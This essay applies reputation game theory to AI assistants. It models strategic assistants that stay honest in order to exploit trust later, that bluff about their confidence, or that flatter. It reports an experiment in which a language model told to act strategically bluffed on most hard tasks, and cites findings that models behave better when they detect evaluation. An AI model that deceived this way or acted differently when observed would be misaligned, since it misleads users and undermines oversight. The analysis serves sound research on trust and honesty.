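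Kreps and Wilson work through an example with *b* = 1/2 and a starting belief of 1/10 that the store is strong. With five or more towns left, even a weak store would fight, so nobody enters. With four left, a weak store might give in, but a fight is still likely enough to keep the competitor out. With three left, a weak store would fight only a third of the time. The probability of a price war is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.4, and the competitor enters. If the store does fight, the belief that it is strong rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.4, or one quarter.

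Even if the starting belief is only one in a thousand, competitors still stay out while more than ten towns remain, because (1/2)¹⁰ is slightly less than 1/1000. Halving the starting belief adds only one town to the final stretch where competitors may enter.

This is the only equilibrium outcome, apart from borderline cases, if fighting never makes the store look weaker. Without that condition, Kreps and Wilson find another equilibrium in which competitors take fighting as a sign of weakness, so even a strong store gives in at first. In a companion article, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied reputation in models with more institutional detail. They also consider a case in which every competitor knows that the store is weak but none is sure that the others know. The store may still fight early on, and competitors who expect this stay out.

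### The same game with an honest assistant

Suppose a user gives an assistant a series of tasks. As in the "sure" example, she gains 3 if she relies on honest work and loses 7 if she relies on dishonest work, so she relies on the assistant only if she expects honest work with probability at least 0.7. After relying on a piece of work, she finds out whether it was honest. An honest assistant always works honestly. A strategic assistant earns 1 for honest work she relies on, 2 for dishonest work she relies on, and nothing if she does the task herself.

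The equilibrium has the same form as in the chain-store game, with 0.7 in place of *b*.

| Tasks left | Lowest belief in honesty at which the user relies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.028 |
| 13 | 0.0097 |
| 20 | 0.0008 |

Suppose there are 100 tasks and the user thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the assistant is honest. A strategic assistant then works honestly on the first 87 tasks, and she relies on it every time. On the 88th it starts to cheat occasionally. From then on she may stop relying on it, and once she stops, she never starts again, because she learns nothing about the assistant from tasks she does herself and needs to be more confident in its honesty as the end approaches. She still gains 3 on each of the first 87 tasks, even though the assistant is almost certainly strategic, whereas with a single task and the same belief she would gain nothing.

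The long honest phase needs no randomization, but in the final stretch both sides must randomize at exact rates, and it is doubtful that trained systems would find those rates. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) reports that in one-shot signaling games with a single semi-separating equilibrium, three of four learning algorithms failed to reach that equilibrium and the fourth reached it only from some starting points.

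Building a reputation requires a player who cares enough about later rounds. In the chain-store game, if a payoff in the next round is worth less than 1/(*a* + 1) of the same payoff now, a weak store gives in to the first competitor. In the assistant example, the cutoff is one half. An assistant that cheats gains 1 extra now but loses all its later earnings, so below that cutoff it cheats on the first task.

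Kreps and Wilson also show that the equilibrium stays the same if a single competitor returns in every round instead of a different one each time. The model can therefore be applied to one person in a long conversation, provided the assistant knows that person's payoffs. If each side is unsure how tough the other is, both may hold out at a loss, each hoping the other gives in first, as in a game of chicken.

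### An adviser who waits for higher stakes

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. An adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it then benefits from exploiting that credibility. In Sobel's model, and in a later version by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, the bad adviser's interests are opposed to those of the person it advises. It sometimes tells the truth to build up its reputation and sometimes lies to take advantage of it.

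The best time for a strategic assistant to deceive depends on the stakes. Suppose a user asks for advice twice, first about something worth 1 to her and then about something worth 10. She gains the stake if she follows good advice and loses it if she follows bad advice. An assistant with opposed interests gains whatever she loses. She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the assistant is honest, so she is willing to follow its advice.

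If the opposed adviser lies on the first question, it gains 1, but the user finds out and ignores its second answer. If it tells the truth first, it loses 1, but the user still trusts it and it gains 10 from the second answer. It therefore tells the truth on the small question and lies on the large one. More generally, the adviser does better by waiting to lie if the second stake is more than twice the first, so with two equal stakes it would lie immediately.

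People often test an assistant on small tasks before giving it large ones. In the example, the user learns nothing from this test because both types pass it, so her belief is still 0.6 when she asks the more important question. The test would reveal more if the assistant didn't expect a larger task to follow, or if the small task were worth more than half as much as the large one. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analyze a related form of repeated cheap talk in which one side controls the stakes, but in their model the doubt is about the receiver's interests.

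### How long a user can keep doubting

The chain-store argument works backward from a last round that everyone knows, but most users don't know which of their conversations with an assistant will be the last. For games without a fixed end, the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a result that doesn't depend on finding the exact equilibrium. As *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) summarizes it, a patient player who faces a long series of short-lived opponents can secure nearly its *Stackelberg payoff*, which is what it would earn if it could publicly commit to its best fixed action. The opponents only need to assign some small probability to the player being a type that always takes that action.

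Dalkıran and Yüksel illustrate the proof with a firm that chooses between high and low effort. Customers buy the expensive version of its product only if they think the probability of high effort is at least one half, and they see afterward what the firm did. If they decline to buy and the firm makes a high effort anyway, they have seen something to which they gave a probability of at most one half. A firm of the honest type would have made a high effort for certain, so the probability they assign to that type at least doubles. Starting from 0.01, it can double six times, to 0.64, but a seventh doubling would take it above 1. Customers can therefore decline in at most six rounds if the firm always makes a high effort.

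The same count works for any level of doubt. Let *μ* be the user's belief that the assistant is the honest type, and let *q* be the probability she gives to honest conduct in the coming round, whichever type she faces. If the conduct turns out to be honest, Bayes' rule changes her belief to

$$\mu'=\frac{\mu}{q}.$$

Suppose that she starts at 0.01 and sees only honest conduct. Every round in which *q* was below 0.9 raises her belief by a factor of more than 1/0.9. After *K* such rounds the belief is at least 0.01/0.9*ᴷ*, which can't exceed 1, so

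$$K\le\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.9}\approx 43.7.$$

She can therefore assign a probability below 0.9 to honest conduct in at most 43 rounds, however long the relationship lasts. These rounds need not be consecutive or come at the beginning.

The limit applies to her doubt about the assistant's conduct, but her doubt about its type can last forever. If she is certain that a strategic assistant would also behave honestly for now, *q* is 1 and she learns nothing about its type from honest conduct. She may see a thousand honest answers and still give the honest type a probability of 0.01. A long record of honesty is good evidence about the next answer under similar circumstances, but it may be no evidence about what the assistant would do if it had more to gain from cheating.

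The same calculation shows that a user who relies on the assistant whenever *q* is at least 0.7 will not rely on it in at most 12 rounds. In the worst case for the assistant, those rounds all come first. If it earns 1 whenever she relies on honest work and each round counts for 99 percent of the one before, consistent honesty guarantees it at least 0.99¹², or 89 percent, of what it would earn if she always relied on it. If each round counts for only 90 percent of the one before, the guarantee falls to 28 percent.

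The count assumes that the user sees the assistant's conduct even in rounds when she doesn't rely on it, for example by looking up the answer and comparing. In the 100-task example she saw nothing in those rounds, so an assistant she had given up on could never show her that it was honest. The theorem also assumes that each opponent considers only the current round. A user who thinks ahead might refuse to rely on an assistant she expects to be honest, perhaps to get a better deal later.

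### What kind of honesty is worth imitating

The theorem concerns the payoff the strategic player can secure, which may not benefit the user. The type this player imitates depends on which types users think are possible. Pei (2023) studies senders who differ in how much lying costs them. They prefer to imitate types with higher lying costs, because those types are more trustworthy and a reputation for behaving like them is more valuable. A sender's best equilibrium payoff depends only on its own lying cost and the highest lying cost among the possible types.

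But a reputation for complete honesty may not be the most profitable one. In the "sure" example, an assistant with commitment did best by bluffing on half of the hard questions, which left the user with no gain. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) shows that, in terms of payoffs, reputation can replace legal commitment for a nearly perfectly patient institution that makes regular public announcements, if the public thinks many behavioral types are possible. An assistant could then acquire a reputation for being honest just often enough that people keep listening. But if the only behavioral type that users consider possible is completely honest, a strategic assistant has to imitate complete honesty.

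Honesty can also mean keeping one's word, which leaves more room to adapt than always taking the same action. In *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022), a firm announces in each period what it will do, then either does it or doesn't. Customers see the current announcement and whether the firm kept its word in the past. An honest firm chooses announcements that serve its own interests but always follows through if it can, while an opportunistic firm can announce and do whatever it likes.

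In their example, a firm that sells high quality earns 1 when costs are low and loses 1 when costs are high, and each happens half the time. A firm known for always supplying high quality would average zero. A firm known for keeping its word can average one half, by promising high quality when costs are low and, when they are high, admitting to low quality and selling nothing. An assistant known for keeping its word could similarly promise a careful check of one answer and admit that another is a quick guess.

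Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a sufficiently patient firm of either type gets nearly its best commitment payoff in every equilibrium, under two conditions. Every possible set of available actions must sometimes occur, including sets with only one action. When the firm makes its announcement, it must also usually know which actions will be available to it, because otherwise it will break promises it meant to keep.

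Without the first condition, that high quality is sometimes the only option, trust may never start. Suppose that honest and opportunistic firms both always announce low quality and deliver it, and that customers would take a promise of high quality as the mark of an opportunist who will break it. An honest firm then gains nothing by promising high quality. Its perfect record doesn't help, because an opportunist that announces and delivers low quality has the same record. But when high quality is the only option, honest firms must promise it, so customers can't treat every such promise as a lie.

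The result can also fail if customers see the whole history of announcements and actions, because an opportunistic firm then has to make the promises an honest firm would make, as well as keep them. The result still holds if customers see only a limited number of past announcements and actions. A user who can scroll back through the whole transcript is closer to the case where it can fail.

### How reputations fade

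The counting argument assumes that the user sees exactly what the assistant did. Usually she sees only a result, such as an answer that turned out wrong, and even an honest assistant is sometimes wrong. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed in 2004 that under such imperfect monitoring, a strategic player can't permanently keep a reputation for behavior that it would have no reason to continue if everyone knew its type.

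A strategic assistant with an excellent reputation can bluff occasionally without losing a user's trust. In the "sure" example, one wrong "sure" was enough to make a user with a belief of 0.8 stop relying on the assistant. If her belief is 0.99, the same error lowers it only to about 0.93, and she attributes the error to bad luck. But if the assistant bluffs regularly, its errors accumulate faster than an honest assistant's would, and she can eventually tell from its record that it is strategic.

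This is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's bound, which also holds under imperfect monitoring. The bound applies to a patient player's total payoff from the beginning, and a reputation can last long enough to provide most of that payoff before it disappears. Its disappearance matters more to a user who joins late, because the assistant may have given early users good advice for years and since started to exploit its reputation.

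Monitoring also fails if an assistant can tell when its conduct is being recorded. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use well above chance, though less reliably than people. The same year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that models were less likely to withhold or distort information when they judged that they were being tested. A strategic type that imitates an honest one under observation would behave this way, but so would a model that ignores later gains and was rewarded in training for good conduct mainly in situations that looked like tests. To show imitation, researchers would have to vary what the model stands to gain later and find that its conduct changes accordingly. Under either explanation,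 a test that both types recognize and pass should not change a user's belief about which type the assistant is.

### When an honest adviser has a reason to lie

So far, the wish for a good reputation has made a bad adviser behave better, at least for a time, but it can also make a good adviser behave worse. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studies an adviser that has the same interests as the person it advises, when that person worries that the adviser might be biased.

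Suppose a user asks an assistant whether her business plan is good. Half of such plans are good, and the assistant's judgment is right three times in four. The assistant may be honest and want her to have an accurate opinion, or it may be a flatterer and want her to think as well of the plan as possible. She considers the two equally likely. If an honest assistant reports its judgment and a flatterer always says "good", her belief that the assistant is honest changes as follows.

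| What the assistant says | How the plan turns out | Belief that the assistant is honest |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | Good | 0.43 |
| "Good" | Bad | 0.20 |
| "Bad" | Either | 1 |

Praising a user's plan lowers the assistant's reputation even when the praise is correct, because flatterers praise more often. The honest assistant cares about its reputation only because it wants the user to believe its next answer. If it thinks the plan is good, calling it bad would lead to a worse decision now but give the assistant more influence later. With the payoffs Morris uses, in which the loss from an error is the square of its size, the assistant should call a good plan bad once the next question matters about 12 times as much as this one.

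The problem then gets worse. If honest assistants often call good plans "bad", the word conveys less information, and lying does less harm because she gives it less weight. She also becomes more suspicious of praise, which gives flatterers a reason to criticize too. Morris proves that the first answer conveys nothing if the later decision matters enough compared with the present one. The loss is therefore certain only when the current decision is relatively unimportant. A longer relationship doesn't reliably solve the problem, since he finds examples of infinitely repeated games in which even an extremely patient good adviser can't convey anything.

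Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki described an even worse case in *Bad Reputation* (2003). Their example is a car mechanic who knows whether an engine needs replacing. Dishonest mechanics always replace it, so an honest one skips necessary replacements to avoid looking like them. Customers who foresee this stay away, so the mechanic has no chance to show that he is honest.

Morris's result depends on the kind of bad adviser people fear. If the bad adviser wants the opposite of what the user wants, as in Sobel's model, telling the truth doesn't harm a good adviser's reputation. The result also depends on whether the adviser can support its claims. An assistant can't prove what it has observed about a business plan, but if it could, concern for its reputation could keep it truthful. A good adviser who valued telling the truth for its own sake would also be more likely to resist the pressure to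 lie.

Advisers who want to appear knowledgeable are tempted instead to slant their reports toward what the listener already believes, and in most models of this kind they do, as Hörner and Onuchic (2026) point out in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*. Hörner and Onuchic consider a human rater with some rough knowledge of her own who chooses between the answers of two chatbots, one that knows the answer and one that guesses. In the best equilibrium for her, the informed chatbot tells the truth. If only one answer fits what she knows, she picks it, and if both fit, she favors the more extreme one. This offsets the guesser's temptation to give moderate answers that are likely to seem plausible. If she tossed a coin whenever both answers fit, the temptation would return. The result shows what a rater could achieve by choosing well, but not whether real raters prefer the more extreme of two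 plausible answers.

### Whose reputation it is

AI companies usually outlast their models, which they replace every few months. A reputation for honesty can carry over to a new model only if users think its honesty is related to the old one's. They may reasonably think so if honesty depends mainly on how the company trains its models and what it is willing to give up for accuracy. If honesty varies unpredictably between versions, each new model has to build its reputation from scratch.

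Suppose the user has a prior of 0.01 and relies on the assistant when she expects honest work with probability at least 0.7. By the counting argument, consistent honesty may then go unrewarded for up to 12 rounds. If each update to the assistant returns her to that prior and she consults each version 100 times, that is at most 12 percent of the rounds. If she consults each version only 20 times, it could be 60 percent, and a strategic assistant would have much less reason to be honest.

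A provider has a longer horizon than any one version of its assistant. It also deals with many users, like the chain store with its many towns, so its reputation depends on whether users learn how it treated others. They can learn this from published tests and complaints, even if each user has only a few conversations. If a version misleads people shortly before its retirement, the provider bears the loss when the next version appears. That gives the provider a reason to train every version to stay honest until it is retired, but the loss can't change a model whose weights are already fixed.

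Replacement can also slow the fading of a good reputation. If users know that each update might have changed the assistant's type, they never become so certain of its honesty that they excuse every error, so the provider always has something to lose by releasing a dishonest version.

Providers also face the incentive that Morris describes. A provider suspected of building flattering assistants or favoring its own products can improve its reputation by training its models to avoid whatever a biased assistant would say, but the models will then leave out some true statements.

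## An assistant that reports its own confidence

Confidence reports are harder to judge than the work in the 100-task example, where the user could see whether each piece she relied on was honest. An assistant that says "sure" and turns out to be wrong may have been bluffing, or just unlucky on a question it usually gets right. If the user ignores the report and does the task herself, she doesn't find out whether the assistant would have succeeded. Arghal and colleagues built the Confidence Game around these two difficulties, solved it for two rounds, and then had a language model play the assistant.

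### Payoffs, honesty and ability

The user has a task that is worth *r* to her when it is done. She can do it herself with effort *e* and always succeed, or delegate it to the assistant for a smaller fee *c* and risk failure. If the assistant succeeds with probability *p*, delegating brings her *rp* − *c* on average, and doing the task herself brings *r* − *e*. She therefore delegates if *p* is at least

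$$\rho^*=1-\frac{e-c}{r}.$$

The "sure" example fits this format. A right answer is worth 10, and relying on the assistant saves the user effort worth 3, net of the fee, so the threshold is 0.7. The assistant earns the fee whenever she delegates, even if its answer is wrong.

The assistant first learns whether the task is easy for it, with success probability *ρ*⁺, or hard, with success probability *ρ*⁻. It then reports one of these two numbers. An honest assistant reports the true one, while a strategic assistant picks the report that earns it the most fees over both rounds. Assistants also differ in ability, and an able one meets easy tasks more often. The assistant's honesty and ability stay fixed throughout the game, and the user is unsure of both. She considers only the current round when she decides, but carries her updated beliefs into the next.

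When a user is unsure of both an assistant's ability and its honesty, a single report can raise her belief in one and lower her belief in the other. Suppose able assistants find 80 percent of tasks easy and the others 20 percent, and the user initially gives each trait an independent probability of one half. If strategic assistants always report high confidence, a low report must come from an honest assistant with a hard task. The user's belief in the assistant's honesty then rises to 1, but her belief in its ability falls to 0.2. A high report lowers her belief in its honesty to one third and raises her belief in its ability to 0.6.

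In the last round, the user goes by the trust index introduced with the "sure" example. In general, the index and the level it has to reach are

$$\Psi=\frac{\Pr(\text{easy})}{\Pr(\text{hard and strategic})},\qquad \Psi^*=\frac{\rho^*-\rho^-}{\rho^+-\rho^*}.$$

The user relies on a high report if Ψ is at least Ψ\* and otherwise rejects every report. The assistant's ability can make up for doubts about its honesty. With the values that Arghal and colleagues use in their experiments, Ψ\* is 1.8. A user who expects 30 percent of tasks to be easy must therefore believe the assistant is honest with a probability of at least 0.76 before she relies on a high report. If she expects half of the tasks to be easy, a probability of 0.44 is enough. If she expects more than 64 percent to be easy, she would rely on high reports even if she knew the assistant was strategic.

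### Why honest reporting unravels

Arghal and colleagues prove that, in every equilibrium they consider, strategic assistants don't report honestly in either round. Honesty fails for the same reason as in the earlier two-round example. A user who expects the truth blames any failure on bad luck, so an assistant that bluffs on a hard task earns the fee and keeps its reputation for honesty. Reporting low confidence would give up the fee and also lower the user's opinion of the assistant's ability.

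In the 100-task example, one dishonest piece of work proved that the assistant was strategic, no matter how honest the user had expected it to be. Here a failure does not prove this, because honest assistants also fail.

The proof for the first round needs the rule that excludes a last-round equilibrium if another is better for both sides. Arghal and colleagues construct a case without this rule in which truthful reporting survives, because a user who has seen a high report later refuses to delegate, even though delegating would benefit both. Even in that case, the assistant earns the same whichever report it sends, so it has no positive reason to tell the truth.

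Only reputation restrains the assistant in this game, because its payoff doesn't depend on being right. In the one-round "sure" example, suppose a right "sure" answer earned it 1 point and a wrong one lost it *f* points. Bluffing on a hard question would then earn 0.3 − 0.7*f* on average, which is negative when *f* exceeds 3/7, while saying "sure" on an easy question would still bring a gain. The user in the Confidence Game can't impose this penalty, but a developer who sets the rewards in training might be able to.

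### Two rounds of the "sure" example

The "sure" example is the special case of the Confidence Game in which all assistants have the same ability. Half of the questions are easy, and the assistant succeeds with probability 0.9 on easy questions and 0.3 on hard ones. In the last round, the user relies on "sure" if she thinks the probability that the assistant is honest is at least one half. The only new quantity is *κ*, which is how much the assistant values a first-round payment relative to a second-round one. A patient assistant has a low *κ*.

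Suppose first that strategic assistants always say "sure". As before, a right "sure" answer then multiplies the odds of honesty by 3/4, and a wrong one multiplies them by 1/8. The user keeps trusting the assistant if the odds stay at least even. After a right answer, this requires starting odds of at least 4/3, so *h* must be at least 4/7, or 0.571. After a wrong answer, it requires starting odds of at least 8, so *h* must be at least 8/9, or 0.889.

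The general formulas of Arghal and colleagues give the same limits. With a share *θ* of easy questions and an average success rate *p̄*, which is 0.6 here, the starting odds at which a failure leaves the user just willing to trust are

$$\frac{(1-\bar p)\,[\Psi^*(1-\theta)-\theta]}{(1-\rho^+)\,\theta^2}=\frac{0.4\times 0.5}{0.1\times 0.25}=8.$$

For a success, *p̄* replaces 1 − *p̄* and *ρ*⁺ replaces 1 − *ρ*⁺, which gives 0.3/0.225, or 4/3.

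These two limits divide the beliefs at which the user trusts the assistant into three regions. Above 0.889 the assistant's reputation is *robust* and survives even a failure. Between 0.571 and 0.889 it is *fragile*, and one wrong "sure" destroys it. Between 0.5 and 0.571 it is *exposed*. Strategic assistants say "sure" so often in this region that the user stops trusting the assistant even after a correct "sure" answer.

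In the robust region, a strategic assistant bluffs on every hard question because it loses nothing if the answer is wrong. In the fragile region, a bluff earns *κ* now but forfeits a later payoff of 1 if the answer is wrong, which happens 70 percent of the time. The assistant therefore always bluffs if *κ* is above 0.7. Arghal and colleagues call this value the *myopia threshold*, and in general it equals 1 − *ρ*⁻.

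A more patient assistant has to bluff, as in the earlier calculation, at a rate *x* that leaves the user's belief at exactly one half after a wrong "sure". An honest assistant is wrong and "sure" with probability 0.05, and a strategic one that bluffs at this rate with probability 0.05 + 0.35*x*, so

$$\frac{h}{1-h}\cdot\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.35x}=1,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x=\frac17\left(\frac{h}{1-h}-1\right).$$

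At *h* = 0.8 this is 3/7, or about 43 percent, the rate found earlier for an assistant that values the second question twice as much as the first. The general formula, reduced to one ability level, agrees:

$$\frac{1-\rho^+}{1-\rho^-}\cdot\frac{\theta^2/(1-h)-\Psi^*\theta(1-\theta)}{\Psi^*(1-\theta)^2-\theta(1-\theta)}=\frac17\cdot\frac{1.25-0.5}{0.25}=\frac37.$$

The table shows how often a strategic assistant bluffs on a hard question in the first round.

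| Honest share *h* | Region | *κ* below 0.7 | *κ* from 0.7 to 1 | *κ* above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Exposed | 3% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.6 | Fragile | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | Fragile | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | Fragile | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | Robust | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Below the myopia threshold, *κ* doesn't appear in the formula for *x*, so making the assistant more patient doesn't make it more honest. Instead, the user forgives errors more often, because an assistant that cares a great deal about the future needs only a small risk of losing her trust to be indifferent between bluffing and admitting doubt. After a wrong "sure", she relies on the next one with probability 1 − *κ*/0.7, which is 2/7 when the second question counts twice as much as the first and 6/7 when it counts ten times as much.

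The share of all hard questions answered with a bluff also rises with trust. Strategic assistants become rarer as *h* rises, but the increase in how often each one bluffs outweighs this. When the assistant is patient, the share is (2*h* − 1)/7, which grows from almost nothing at *h* = 0.5 to one ninth at 0.889. Over that range, the user's average gain in the first round falls from about 1 to 0.78. Her second-round gain of 2*h* − 1 rises by more than that, so she still benefits overall from a more honest population.

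All of this assumes that she notices when an answer she relied on was wrong. If she notices only half of the errors, the assistant loses her trust after 35 percent of its bluffs on hard questions instead of 70 percent. At *h* = 0.8, the myopia threshold falls to 0.35, and an assistant with *κ* = 0.5 goes from bluffing on 43 percent of hard questions to bluffing on all of them.

In the "sure" example, saying "unsure" can only improve the assistant's reputation. In the full game, the user is also uncertain about the assistant's ability, and "unsure" suggests that the task is hard and therefore that the assistant is less able. Admitting doubt can then lose the user's trust. Where it would, patient strategic assistants bluff more often than the formula for *x* implies, until "unsure" is strong enough evidence of honesty to offset the evidence of lower ability.

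### When a strategic assistant hides an easy task

Arghal and colleagues also find equilibria in which strategic assistants claim to be unsure of tasks they will probably get right. This benefits them only if the user takes a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest assistants make a high report a better sign, because they report high confidence on every easy task. Strategic assistants can reverse the meaning of the report only if they outnumber honest ones, so *h* must be below one half.

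In one of their examples, 15 percent of assistants are honest and the rest are strategic, while 70 percent are able. Able assistants find 95 percent of tasks easy, and the others find 65 percent easy. All assistants succeed on 80 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones, and the user delegates only if the probability of success is at least 0.725. In equilibrium, strategic assistants report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on 30 percent of hard ones. Tasks with a low report then succeed with probability 0.725, and those with a high report with probability of only about 0.67. The user never delegates after a high report and delegates after five sixths of low ones.

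When the assistant expects to fail at a hard task, it hides the evidence by sending a high report, which makes the user do the task herself. She never sees the assistant fail, and a high report is the message most honest assistants send, so she trusts it in the next round.

This can't happen in the "sure" example. Honest assistants say "unsure" only on hard questions, which they seldom get right, so a right answer after "unsure" suggests that the assistant is strategic. That would lower the user's trust, so the assistant would gain nothing by reserving "unsure" for easy questions. In the full game, a right answer also raises the user's belief in the assistant's ability, which can outweigh the loss of trust. Even then, people would have to interpret "I'm probably wrong" as a recommendation. Speakers of a shared language are unlikely to adopt that interpretation, and the experiments found almost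 no sign of it.

### A language model in the assistant's role

Arghal and colleagues ran their experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025 with freely downloadable weights. They told it that it was a strategic, high-ability agent, that it would earn 0.10 each time the user delegated, and that it should maximize its total payoff over two rounds. They also told it its true chance of success, 0.85 or 0.15, so any false report came from the incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. The model had to estimate how much each report would earn it in each round, then choose a report.

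They varied the user's belief in the assistant's honesty and in its ability over five values each, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the weight on the first round over four values, for a total of 100 combinations. They ran 20 trials for each combination and kind of task, and collected 3,999 valid reports.

The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98 percent of those it would probably get right. The first figure was at least 50 percent in 75 of the 100 combinations and reached 90 percent in the worst one. The 56 percent average includes 36 combinations in which, according to the theory, the user trusts the assistant so little that no report could affect the assistant's payoff.

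The model bluffed on about 72 percent of hard tasks in the conditions where the theory predicts it would bluff on all of them. Patience also affected its bluffing where the theory predicts no effect. The theory predicts a jump in bluffing at the myopia threshold only when the assistant's reputation is fragile. The model's bluffing rate jumped by 12 percentage points at the threshold when its reputation was fragile, but by 16 points when its reputation was robust and a failure could not damage it.

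The payoff estimates help explain this. In 95 percent of the cases where its estimates for the two reports differed, the model chose the report it had rated higher, but the estimates were too pessimistic. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the probability of delegation at 68 percent on average, and when the next round's fee was guaranteed, it expected less than half the fee. The model seems to have estimated the payoffs differently from trial to trial and followed its latest estimate, so the 56 percent is probably not a deliberate mixture like the 3/7 in the "sure" example.

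In a second experiment, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and reported its confidence as any number from 0 to 1. Nobody told it how likely it was to be right. Arghal and colleagues asked each question once on its own and once as part of the game.

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence on right answers minus that on wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
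| Accuracy when confidence is 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model was already overconfident outside the game, and the incentives doubled its overconfidence. The second row matters more to a user. She could correct for a model that always reports 20 points too much by subtracting 20. But if it reports nearly the same confidence for right and wrong answers, no correction will help her tell them apart.

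These results are good evidence that a language model can work out that bluffing is to its advantage and then bluff, but much weaker evidence of how deployed assistants behave. Arghal and colleagues assigned the model the strategic role and told it that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, so they did not test whether it would take on that role in an ordinary conversation. They tested only one model, which is no longer recent. The 56 percent figure comes from one version of the prompt. The model made many false high reports and few false low ones with every version they tried, but how much it bluffed and what affected its bluffing changed with the wording.

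### What the bluffing costs the user

These experiments had no human participants. To measure the harm from bluffing, Arghal and colleagues used the model's measured reporting rates to calculate a simulated user's payoffs over two rounds. They compared the user's loss with the gains from delegation, meaning what an honest assistant would add over having no assistant. A naive user, who believes every report, loses 68 percent of these gains.

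They then calculated the payoff of a sophisticated user, who knows how often the model bluffs and responds as well as she can. She would still lose 71 percent as much as the naive user, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. The naive user could avoid the other 29 percent of her loss by being suitably skeptical. Both users lose about 48 points of the gains from delegation, and the naive user loses about 20 more.

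The one-round "sure" example shows how these losses differ. An honest assistant would bring the user an average gain of 1 per question. If 80 percent of assistants are honest, a naive user relies on every "sure" and gains 0.6. A sophisticated user does the same, because "sure" is still reliable enough, so the whole loss of 0.4 is lost information. If only a quarter are honest, the naive user still relies on "sure" and gets −0.5, while the sophisticated user ignores the assistant and gets 0. The naive user's total loss is then 1.5, of which 1 is lost information and 0.5 is due to naivety. Arghal and colleagues find the same tendency, with the share of the loss that no user can recover rising from 59 percent when the belief in honesty is 0.1 to 95 percent when it is 0.9.

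More capable assistants reduce the naive user's loss but don't eliminate it. If every assistant is strategic and none is able, she loses 562 percent of the gains from delegation, so she would be much better off without an assistant. If all are able, she still loses 36 percent. She breaks even when 64 percent are able. Above 73 percent, she does better than a sophisticated user who misjudges how many assistants are honest and able, because that user rejects too much good work.

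The simulated user never delegates in order to learn. A real person might give an unfamiliar assistant a few unimportant tasks to see how its confident answers turn out, which would make it less of a problem that the user sees no outcome after a rejection. Arghal and colleagues also model only two rounds, with the second standing for everything that comes later. This keeps the basic trade-off between a fee now and a reputation later, but it can't show trust building slowly or declining late. Their argument against honest reporting seems likely to hold with more rounds, because failures would still be uninformative if the user expected honesty, but they prove it only for two.

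### Errors that nobody notices and answers that somebody checks

In the Confidence Game, the user always sees the outcome of a task she delegates. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) studies a seller whose lies often go unnoticed. The seller offers used phones to a series of buyers, each of whom buys at most once and sees only the seller's current claim and a public credibility score. The score rises when the seller admits that a phone is bad, falls when a buyer catches a lie, and stays the same after an undetected lie.

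Suppose the seller lies about a share *u* of the bad phones, and buyers detect a share *γ* of the lies. The score *r* settles where the expected rises and falls cancel:

$$(1-u)(1-r)=\gamma u r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{1-u}{1-u+\gamma u}.$$

A seller who lies about half of the bad phones, and is caught in one lie out of five, ends up with a score of 0.83, although its true honesty rate is 0.5. Arcaklioglu and Eksin call this difference the *credibility premium*. They show that when the score adjusts slowly, the premium is all the seller gains from managing its credibility. If buyers know *γ* and correct the score for it, the seller does best by always telling the truth or always lying. An assistant's public rating could carry the same premium if users report only the errors they discover.

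Arcaklioglu and Eksin find that, in the slow-adjustment limit, no policy earns the seller more than holding the score at one well-chosen level. This includes policies that repeatedly build up a high score and then run it down by lying. Such cycles do earn more when demand is seasonal, which resembles Sobel's adviser waiting for higher stakes before lying, and wide swings earn more when switching between honesty and lying is costly. The main model assumes that buyers take the score at face value. Arcaklioglu and Eksin don't claim that this is an equilibrium, so the premium measures what a seller can earn from buyers who fail to correct for missing complaints.

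Users can also look for errors on purpose. In *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025), the receiver chooses in each round whether to trust a message or check it. Checking reduces the receiver's payoff but always reveals the truth, and a detected lie ends the relationship. Both sides have reputations, because the sender may be a type that is always honest and the receiver may be a type that always checks. The sender sees whether the receiver checked, so the sender learns from a single unchecked round that the receiver isn't the always-checking type.

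In equilibrium, the receiver checks when its belief that the sender is honest falls below a cutoff, and a strategic sender lies only when it thinks the receiver is unlikely to be vigilant. Checks become rarer as clean results accumulate. If a strategic sender lies half the time, one clean check raises the receiver's belief that the sender is honest from 0.5 to 0.67. Lukyanov also shows that a punishment phase of limited length can produce the same cutoffs as ending the relationship. The exact cutoffs deserve some caution because the September 2025 version of the paper defines the gain from lying as what the sender gets when the receiver trusts, but its equation for the sender's payoff includes that gain even when a check catches the lie.

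Lukyanov's receiver learns about the sender only by withholding trust, whereas the user in the Confidence Game learns only by granting it. Which model fits an assistant depends on the task. If a user asks for a program, she learns whether it works by running it. If she asks for a summary of a long contract, she may rely on it for years without learning whether it is accurate, unless she reads the contract. As she comes to trust the assistant's summaries, she will read fewer contracts and learn less about whether that trust is still justified.

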